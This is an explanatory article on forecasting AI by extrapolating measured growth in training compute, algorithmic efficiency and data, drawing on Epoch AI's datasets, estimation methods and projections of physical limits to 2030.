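# Forecasting AI by extrapolating measured trends in compute, data and algorithms

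## What the method is and why Epoch AI argues for it

Trend extrapolation is a way of forecasting artificial intelligence from the resources that go into it. A forecaster measures how much computation and data developers use to train AI models, and how quickly their algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The forecaster then fits a growth rate to each quantity, projects it some years ahead, and estimates what a model built with the projected resources could do. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute led by Jaime Sevilla, maintains large public datasets for this purpose and is the method's most prominent advocate. Much of the disagreement about the method concerns the last step, which, unlike most of the other steps, deals with something that can't be counted.

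### Units and conversions

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. For large models it now exceeds 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros), so forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten.

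If training compute multiplies by g each year, it grows by log10(g) orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 12 × log10(2) / log10(g) months. At 5× a year, close to the pace Epoch AI has measured for the largest models, compute grows by log10(5) ≈ 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 12 × 0.301 / 0.699 ≈ 5.2 months.

Working in orders of magnitude (OOMs) prevents a common mistake in comparing growth rates. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an October 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan compared growth in training compute of 4× a year with hardware improvement of 35% a year and got a twelvefold gap. Sevilla had him redo the comparison in OOMs, which gave about 0.6 a year against 0.12, a ratio of roughly five. The second ratio is more useful because growth compounds, so hardware improving at 35% a year takes nearly five years to quadruple, while training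 compute takes one.

Scaling laws connect these quantities to performance. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, commonly in the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) in the training data. E is a floor that no amount of scale removes; the researchers estimate it along with the other constants. Larger N and larger D both cost compute, so a projection of compute can become a projection of loss. Sevilla cautioned Filan that each such law holds for one architecture and training method, and that dozens of papers have arrived at slightly different ones.

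### From a blog post to a database

The method in its present form goes back to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They argued that algorithms, data and compute drive AI progress, but that only compute was easy to track. Their estimates were simple enough to check by hand. For example, the developers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had reported training it for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU could perform at most 1.58 × 10^12 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Amodei and Hernandez assumed that training used a third of that capacity, which gives a total of about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Adding up the operations the network performed on each image gave a similar total, 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

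OpenAI's "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs in its sample had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. It cautioned against being confident that this growth would stop soon, but conceded that past trends could not show how long it would last. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled roughly every two years until 2012, with little sign of the booms and busts described in most histories of AI funding.

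Then the trend appeared to stop. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. At OpenAI's rate, it would have doubled about ten times.

Sevilla began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and was surprised to find almost no systematic work on trends in the field beyond OpenAI's post. He and Pablo Villalobos started a table of about a hundred important machine learning papers, recording each model's size and the resources used to train it. Sevilla paused his doctorate and put out a call for volunteers (Henshall, 2024, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*).

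In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues plotted 121 systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of their training compute. Before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, about the pace of Moore's law. From around 2010 it doubled every 4 to 9 months. They also saw a separate group of very large corporate models, beginning with the Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015. Training compute for this group started two to three orders of magnitude above the rest and grew more slowly.

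| Analysis | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | about 12× |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | OpenAI's, plus 7 | over 24 months | under 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale | 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

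Sevilla and colleagues blamed the earlier disagreement on small samples and the assumption of a single trend. That seems right, but their own split was partly a matter of judgment. They chose the large-scale models by intuition, justified the choice statistically afterwards, and wrote that the data allowed other interpretations. A forecaster has to decide which models to include before fitting a trend, and that decision can greatly change the forecast. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies compute about 200,000 times, one of 5.7 months about 1,500 times, and one of 9.9 months less than 70 times.

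The volunteers became an organization, Epoch AI, in April 2022, with seven founding members. Epoch AI analyzed trends in machine learning and built quantitative models of when advanced AI would arrive, using the trends to set the models' parameters. Sevilla told Henshall that he wanted to do for AI what the economist William Nordhaus had done for climate change.

The hand-built table has since grown into a database of more than 3,200 systems that is free to download. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the compute needed to qualify rises as models grow. The institute also tracks chip sales, uses satellite images and permits to follow the construction of large data centers, and runs benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported 21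 full-time staff and $10.3 million in funds raised.

Some of that money comes from the companies whose progress Epoch AI measures. Google DeepMind commissioned a study extrapolating AI to 2030, and OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In the institute's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla admitted that it had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to FrontierMath contributors who asked, and that OpenAI's sole access to the benchmark had lowered confidence in its models' scores. He describes the institute as neutral on AI policy and on whether faster AI progress is good.

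### Sevilla's case for the method

Sevilla told Filan that scale is among the best predictors of a model's performance, and that training compute is the best measure of scale. Labs have become reluctant to publish the figure, but outsiders can estimate it because a training run needs a certain number of chips for a certain length of time. For Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch's researchers made one estimate from the hardware Google probably had and another by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they knew. The two roughly agreed, at around 5 × 10^25 FLOP, though Sevilla warned that this could be off by a factor of five. A large part of the method's appeal is that it tolerates such errors. When compute grows 5× a year, an error of that size shifts a forecast by only one year.

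He also relies on the smoothness of past growth, though he could not fully explain it. He told Filan that the question of where the straight lines come from "keeps me awake at night." Growing budgets account for most of the increase, so the puzzle is why companies raise their spending so evenly. One guess was that a very large run can fail expensively, so developers scale up in stages and learn as they go. Another was that developers have a reason to wait, since next year's algorithms and chips will get more out of the same money. Both are plausible, but neither explains why the rate is 4× or 5× a year, so confidence in the trend rests mainly on its past record.

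Filan then cited Philip Tetlock's finding that people who work hard at forecasting can match intelligence analysts with access to classified material, and asked whether Epoch could see the direction of AI better than the AI companies. Sevilla thought it could to some extent, because the companies focus on the details while Epoch looks at the overall picture, though he would love to have more of those details. Elsewhere in the interview he said that AI companies already know much of what Epoch works out, which weakens the claim to a better view. He makes a stronger case for publishing in *What is Epoch?*, where he wrote that without public data, policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and late picture of a technology they have to make decisions about.

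Filan's own example was *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI's near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, wrote it in August 2021. Its entry for 2024 puts the most compute used in any single training run at "something like 5x10^25 FLOPs." Filan came across the line in 2024 with Epoch's figure for Gemini Ultra fresh in his mind, and found the match a little freaky.

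The match is some evidence that extrapolation works. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had looked at work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, seen how fast models were growing, and extrapolated. His prediction for three years ahead was the right order of magnitude. But it is only one number, Filan noticed the match after the fact, and the estimate it matches is uncertain by a factor of five. Other parts of the forecast were less accurate. Kokotajlo predicted that companies would train no substantially bigger models in 2024, but Collier points out that some did. Kokotajlo also expected a chip shortage to ease, but it got worse.

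### Other ways to forecast AI

The obvious alternative is to ask experts. Sevilla gave the example of AI Impacts, a research group that relies more than Epoch does on surveys and on analogies with other technologies. Experts know things that aren't in any database, but they disagree widely, and it can be hard to see why. Henshall contrasts Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected human-level AI in the "reasonably close-ish future," with Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, who said it would take a long time. When a forecast uses measured trends, a critic can at least point to the assumption that is wrong. People can still disagree, though, even with the same data. In 2024, Epoch's own staff gave dates for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution that ranged from a decade to a century away.

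Sevilla thinks researchers should study AI itself rather than rely on analogies, though he does use them. To explain why no company would plan a ten-year training run, he recalled a project to sequence human DNA that lost to a rival that started years later with better technology. An analogy like this can suggest a mechanism, but forecasters still have to get growth rates from AI data.

A third approach is to look at what AI can do today and assume more of the same. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), from Epoch's newsletter, describes failures of this approach. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne argued that automating a task depended on whether a programmer could write rules for every contingency, and deep learning proved them wrong within a decade. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do left out programming, mathematics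 and image generation.

Erdil argues mainly against the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of tasks (by wages) that language models might affect, assumed that automating 23% of those would be cost-effective, and applied a cost saving of around 15%. Erdil accepts this calculation as an estimate of the effect of somewhat better chatbots, but he objects that it leaves out every task AI cannot do yet, where he expects most of the gains.

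This argument only partly supports Epoch's method. Erdil grants that extrapolating past performance is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does passably. For other tasks, where he has no trend to extend, he would reason from the resources a task requires, using the human brain as a benchmark. Projecting inputs avoids the mistake of assuming that future AI will resemble present AI, but it doesn't show which new abilities those inputs will lead to.

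### Compute thresholds in law

When Filan asked what decisions Epoch's work had changed, Sevilla pointed to regulation. Compute matters to AI development, and governments can measure it and restrict access to it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on the developers of such models. US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set additional requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

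Sevilla did not know how officials had chosen the American figure. He had "a big suspicion" that they looked at Epoch's data and picked a level that no model had reached but that companies might attempt within a year. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Henshall that the database had been invaluable to policymakers working on such thresholds. Heim co-founded Epoch, so he was well placed to know but was not a neutral source. Neither man named an official who had used the data to set the number.

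President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Under his own order of June 2026, number 14409, agencies are instead to use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which models it covers, and companies submit to review voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

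Europe kept a compute threshold, but the same growth trend that makes a threshold easy to choose also makes it outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which uses Epoch's data, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own count that regulators will have to either cope with a great many models or keep raising the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the AI Act allows updates to the threshold but contains no formula for them, and that raising it to 10^26 has been recommended. If training compute grows 5× a year, it would make up that tenfold increase in about 17 months.

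## Measuring growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

The figure of 5× a year is an estimate based on patchy data, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model and forecasters have to infer it. Forecasts also depend on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute developers need, and that rate is far less certain.

### Estimating the compute behind one model

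Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills in its database, describes three methods. Its researchers prefer to count operations when they can. For a language model,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N parameters and D tokens, counting a token again each time the model goes back over the same text. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 2 FLOP per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, or another 4. In a "mixture of experts" model, where only some parameters are active for any one token, N is the active number.

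The formula is simple, but its result can be very uncertain when an input is unknown. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) reproduces Epoch's calculation for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and a training set of about 10.7 billion tokens, but OpenAI did not report how many passes it made through that data. One later paper gives 12 passes, and another gives 20 or 100. Epoch used 20, for a total of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. The total would be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP with 12 passes and nearly 10^22 with 100.

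The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips sit idle while data moves from memory or between chips. For example, OpenAI reported training its image model ImageGPT for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. At an assumed utilization of 30%, that gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

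When a developer discloses almost nothing about a new model, Epoch AI's researchers estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then use the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from any study of how scores depend on compute, since the reasoning would be circular.

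Epoch combined the last two methods to estimate that Gemini Ultra was trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sevilla told Filan that the hardware estimate required guessing how many of its own AI chips Google had used and for how long. Small errors in those guesses could easily add up to the factor of five that he allowed for. On chips capable of 10^15 operations a second, a run of this size would take about 14,500 chips working for 100 days at 40% utilization. If Google had used twice as many chips as the researchers guessed, for 50% longer, and at 50% utilization rather than an assumed 30%, the estimate would be five times too low. The benchmark method is some protection against such errors, but it would overestimate the size of the run if Google used its compute more efficiently than earlier developers did.

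Secrecy has made such guesswork more common. Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence levels, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 is in the widest band because its figure, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. At 5× a year, a factor of 31 is a little over two years of growth.

The trend is more reliable than the individual entries. Random errors mostly cancel when a forecaster fits a line to dozens of models, and an error common to all of them moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows over time is more serious because it does change the slope. Labs now disclose less than they used to, so the newest points are the least reliable, and points at the end of a line affect its slope the most. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked developers to publish their training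 compute routinely, partly because this would help separate the effects of scale from those of new algorithms.

### Fitting a growth rate

To get a growth rate, a forecaster plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fits a straight line:

log10 C = a + b × t

With t in years, compute grows by a factor of 10^b a year, so a slope of 0.7 means 5×. Epoch uses release dates because outsiders seldom know when training began. Filan pointed out that a company can therefore shift its place on the graph by announcing a model earlier or later. At this pace, compute grows by about 14% a month. A constant delay between training and release would not change the slope, but the graph would lag behind the labs' internal models. In 2024, Sevilla advised expecting those models to be two or even four times larger than the released ones.

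The choice of models matters much more. In a 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Edu Roldán fitted lines to several selections from the same database:

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
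| Top 10, with the AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

Training compute grew fastest for language models as a whole because they started far below the largest AI systems and caught up around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. The two AlphaGo systems used most of their compute to simulate games of Go. They used so much, so early, that later growth looks slow. Including them lowers the recent growth rate from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, or from 1,300-fold to 390-fold over five years.

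Sevilla and Roldán estimated that training compute grows 4–5× a year and checked this by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. For December 2023, when Gemini Ultra came out, a rate of 4× gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a rate of 5× gives 8 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra falls between the two. This is a weak test, since the rates came partly from models released after GPT-3. Using only earlier data, Sevilla and Roldán got 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier ones. Those rates would have put Gemini Ultra between 2 × 10^25 and almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifteenfold range that includes Epoch's estimate.

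Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, making it the largest run it knew of. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 4.3× a year, within the range that Sevilla and Roldán had recommended the year before.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020 for language models in the top five by compute, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

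### Where the growth comes from

In a separate analysis of 63 frontier models, Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69× a year, the length of the run 1.53×, and the speed of each chip 1.41×. In orders of magnitude, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6×, against 4.2× for the compute of the same group of models, because developers disclosed different details for different models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year. Utilization may have contributed too, but Epoch had data on it for just 22 models and left it out.

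Some of the gain in chip speed comes from less precise arithmetic, because chips process numbers with fewer bits faster. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones and, more recently, partly to 8-bit ones. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

Faster chips can also be more expensive, so forecasting the cost of compute requires data on performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, this has improved by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The cost of training has meanwhile risen 3.5× a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2× a year, close to the measured growth in compute. On these figures, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

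One of Sevilla's explanations for why budgets rise so evenly is the advantage of waiting. As an example, he told Filan that GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019, and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just trained an equivalent for about $700.

Gundlach estimates that the cost in that example fell by about 70×, with algorithms contributing a factor of only 3, measured in FLOP saved. The estimate uses a lower original cost of about $50,000. By 2024, hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation by Gundlach's estimate, and Karpathy's version needed only about a third as many operations. The remaining factor of about two came from keeping the chips busier. Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

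### Estimating algorithmic progress

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 published models and estimated statistically how the compute needed to reach a given loss had changed over time. It would have been better to train models with each year's methods and measure that compute directly, but almost nobody had done so.

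They began with the scaling law that relates loss to model size N and data D, and replaced both quantities with "effective" ones that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates of progress. If N_eff is ten times N, the model predicts text as well as a model ten times larger built with the reference year's methods. The researchers chose the constants that best fit the models' losses on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text.

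Since compute is about 6ND, the two kinds of progress combine. If T_N and T_D are the times in which effective size and effective data double, the compute needed for a given loss halves in a time T_C, where

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, doubling times of 24 months for size and 12 months for data would halve the compute needed every 8 months. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model, tested them on held-out data, and also estimated a halving time of roughly 8 months, or a gain of 2.8× a year. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months. In the NeurIPS version, they kept the central estimate but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year.

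Their estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000× when extended over the period from 2014 to 2023. The researchers were wary of this number because no comparison in their dataset showed a gain even half as large. They also attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to greater scale.

The method makes two assumptions that could seriously distort the result. One is that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Sevilla told Filan that this issue, scale dependence, was "the bane of my existence." The other is that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms and data. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower.

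### Gains that grow with scale

Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls with training compute C as C^(−p) under an old algorithm and as C^(−q) under a new one. The factor by which the new algorithm reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss then changes as C^(1 − p/q). If p and q are equal, this factor is the same at every scale, as Ho and colleagues assumed. If p is three quarters of q, the factor grows as C^0.25, so it is ten times larger for a run that is 10,000 times larger. Someone who looks only at published models, which got larger nearly every year, could mistake this growth for a steady stream of new ideas.

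Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing ideas by taking a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and replacing its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9× more efficient than with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers displaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76×, nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000× estimated by Ho and colleagues.

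The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale when both were trained at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A modern transformer and one with several components from around 2017 improved with scale at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the later changes to those components save a constant proportion of compute.

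Gundlach and colleagues could account for an efficiency gain of 3,360× when they extrapolated to a typical compute budget for 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. The switch to transformers supplied 352×. Another 3.7× came from adopting the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law, under which data increases in step with model size. Developers had previously put too much of their compute into size. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain.

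They also found that the rate of progress depends on the architecture used as the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, accepted much of the criticism in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, writing that "almost all existing estimates of software progress were misleading." But Ho did not want to rely too heavily on one paper, and its experiments had used at most 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about models at 10^23. The paper's total has since proved unstable. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930× in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, about twice the figure in their later revision. The share due to scale-dependent changes was more stable, staying close to 90%.

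Ho also thought that scale could not fully explain the progress, since models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data seemed a more likely cause. Ho's best guess for all software progress, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

### How much comes from data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better models separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models using combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by 12×, and six years of better models cut it by 3.7×. The gains were mostly independent of each other, so together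 they come to about 44×, or 1.9× a year.

The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think the main value of better architectures was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment at a fixed small scale would not measure.

Gundlach is less convinced that data quality explains so much, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 by going over a small dataset many times, and some of the later saving came from using more text once. Gundlach puts the gain from quality alone at perhaps 2–4× over the period. In the same essay, Gundlach analyzes a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Efficiency improved by about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026 with data and model size held constant, and by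 about 2.2× a year with a rough allowance for data.

### Catching up with an existing model

Aaron Scher's estimate is far higher than all of these. Scher tracked the least training compute that any model had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell by 16× to 60× a year, depending on how one averages the levels.

The method is direct but can produce absurd results, such as a rate of 30,000× a year at one capability level. Epoch AI illustrates how this happens with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and had used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

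Even a sound estimate of this kind would include gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Estimates normally leave out the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it does much less to help the leading developer reach a new one.

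### Which rate a forecaster needs

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss relative to an LSTM, as compute grew from 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Gundlach | Loss at a small, fixed size on fixed data | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

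The catch-up rate is needed to forecast how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model. Forecasting how good the best model will be requires the rate at the frontier, which is multiplied by growth in compute to get growth in effective compute. Nobody outside the labs has measured the frontier rate by experiment. Patel and Han's largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of the compute that went into Grok 4.

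With training compute growing 5× a year, effective compute grows 14× a year using Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8× for algorithmic efficiency, and 50× using Ho's later guess of 10×. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much more uncertain than growth in compute, for which Epoch's interval is only 4× to 6×.

Growth in algorithmic efficiency may also depend on growth in compute. The estimate of 2.8× a year for efficiency comes from a period when compute was growing about 4× a year. If compute growth fell to 2×, a forecaster who treated the two rates as independent would expect effective compute to grow 5.6× a year. But if all the efficiency gains had depended on scale, compute growth and efficiency growth would both halve in orders of magnitude. Efficiency would then grow about 1.7× a year, and effective compute only 3.3×. Better data can improve efficiency without a larger training run,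 so the true figure for effective compute is probably between 3.3× and 5.6×.

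## Projecting the trends and checking what could stop them

The simplest projection multiplies the latest measured value by a constant growth rate:

C(t) = C0 × g^t

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. If training compute grows 4× a year, it will be 4^4.5 = 512 times as large four and a half years later, at the start of 2030, or about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Growth of 5× a year gives 7 × 10^29, and growth of 6×, the top of Epoch AI's interval, gives 1.6 × 10^30. The highest of these projections is about six times the lowest, but growth of 5× a year would reach the 4× projection for 2030 only seven or eight months early.

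In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, the starting point for this projection, as the largest known training run. If the record grew 5× a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, but labs disclose too little for outsiders to check.

### Two calculations from 2024

A growth rate contains no information about chip factories or power stations, so Epoch's researchers compare the projected line with what the world could supply. Sevilla made two such comparisons for Filan in 2024. He began with chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, was making about a million H100s a year, then Nvidia's leading AI chip:

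10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 10^7 seconds = 10^28 FLOP

Ten million seconds is a little under four months. Sevilla assumed that one developer could get every chip and run it at full utilization. At a more typical utilization of 40%, the total falls to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. He also noted that TSMC used only about 5% of its advanced wafers for Nvidia's GPUs and could plausibly raise that share tenfold. With stockpiling and faster chips as well, he thought a run using the world's entire supply might eventually reach 10^30 FLOP.

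For data, he took 400 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web and the Chinchilla rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter:

4 × 10^14 tokens ÷ 20 = 2 × 10^13 parameters

6 × (2 × 10^13) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP

In 2024 there was enough text for a training run five times larger than a year's production of H100s could support. A simple projection from Grok 4 passes 5 × 10^28 FLOP during 2028.

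### The stock of text

Epoch's researchers also projected that developers would be training on all public text by around 2028. The date depends on how fast datasets grow. GPT-2's training set held about 10.7 billion tokens in 2019, and the largest known sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion. That is growth of nearly 4× a year, though two endpoints are a weak basis for a trend. At that rate, developers would need 400 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. If they instead increase data in proportion to model size, datasets grow as the square root of compute. With compute growing 5× a year, datasets would grow 2.2× a year, and public text would last until 2028.

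The size of the stock is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, but the figure could be 100 trillion counting only text already collected, or 3,000 trillion including private data. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute rises with the square of the data, so a fivefold error in the stock of text becomes a 25-fold error in the largest possible run. That is two years of growth if compute grows 5× a year. Sevilla expected images and video to triple the usable data, enough for roughly ten times the compute.

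Developers can also have models write training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in programming and mathematics, because developers can generate many candidates and keep the correct ones. Epoch AI estimated how much compute this would take for a new model with ten times the training compute of the model that writes its data. The older model has about a third as many parameters (1/√10), so it normally uses about 0.6N FLOP to write a token, where N is the new model's size. Having it reason step by step raises the quality of its output to the new model's level but takes ten times as much compute, or about 6N FLOP per token, the same as training on the token. Synthetic data would therefore double the compute needed, which would delay the trend by about five months if training compute grows 5× a year.

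That estimate was speculative, because nobody had yet shown that the technique worked in large-scale pretraining. Models trained on too much of their own output can also get worse, a problem called model collapse.

Reinforcement learning has since made the stock of text a less useful guide to when scaling must stop. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts at a task, so developers need tasks with answers they can check. In *Straight lines on graphs*, the blogger joelbkr points out that building such tasks for every kind of problem is expensive, and that skills learned on one kind carry over imperfectly to others. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* also raises the possibility that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already acquired from text, in which case running out of text would still matter.

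### Power, chips and latency

The 2024 study covered four physical limits. For each one, Epoch AI estimated what a single developer could obtain by 2030 and the largest training run this would allow.

| Limit | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
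| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Taking the limits together, the researchers judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. This is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and growth of 4× a year would lead to a run of that size. They expected power to limit growth first, then chips.

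Their estimate for power started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. On the same assumptions, the 7 × 10^29 FLOP of the 5× projection would take about 20 gigawatts. All US data centers together had a capacity of around 40 gigawatts in 2024, most of it not for AI.

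No single campus on the study's list could supply 20 gigawatts, so a developer would have to spread the training run over several regions. The researchers thought the network connections were manageable and that gas or solar plants could be built in under two years. They were less sure about the grid, because new transmission lines take about ten years to build.

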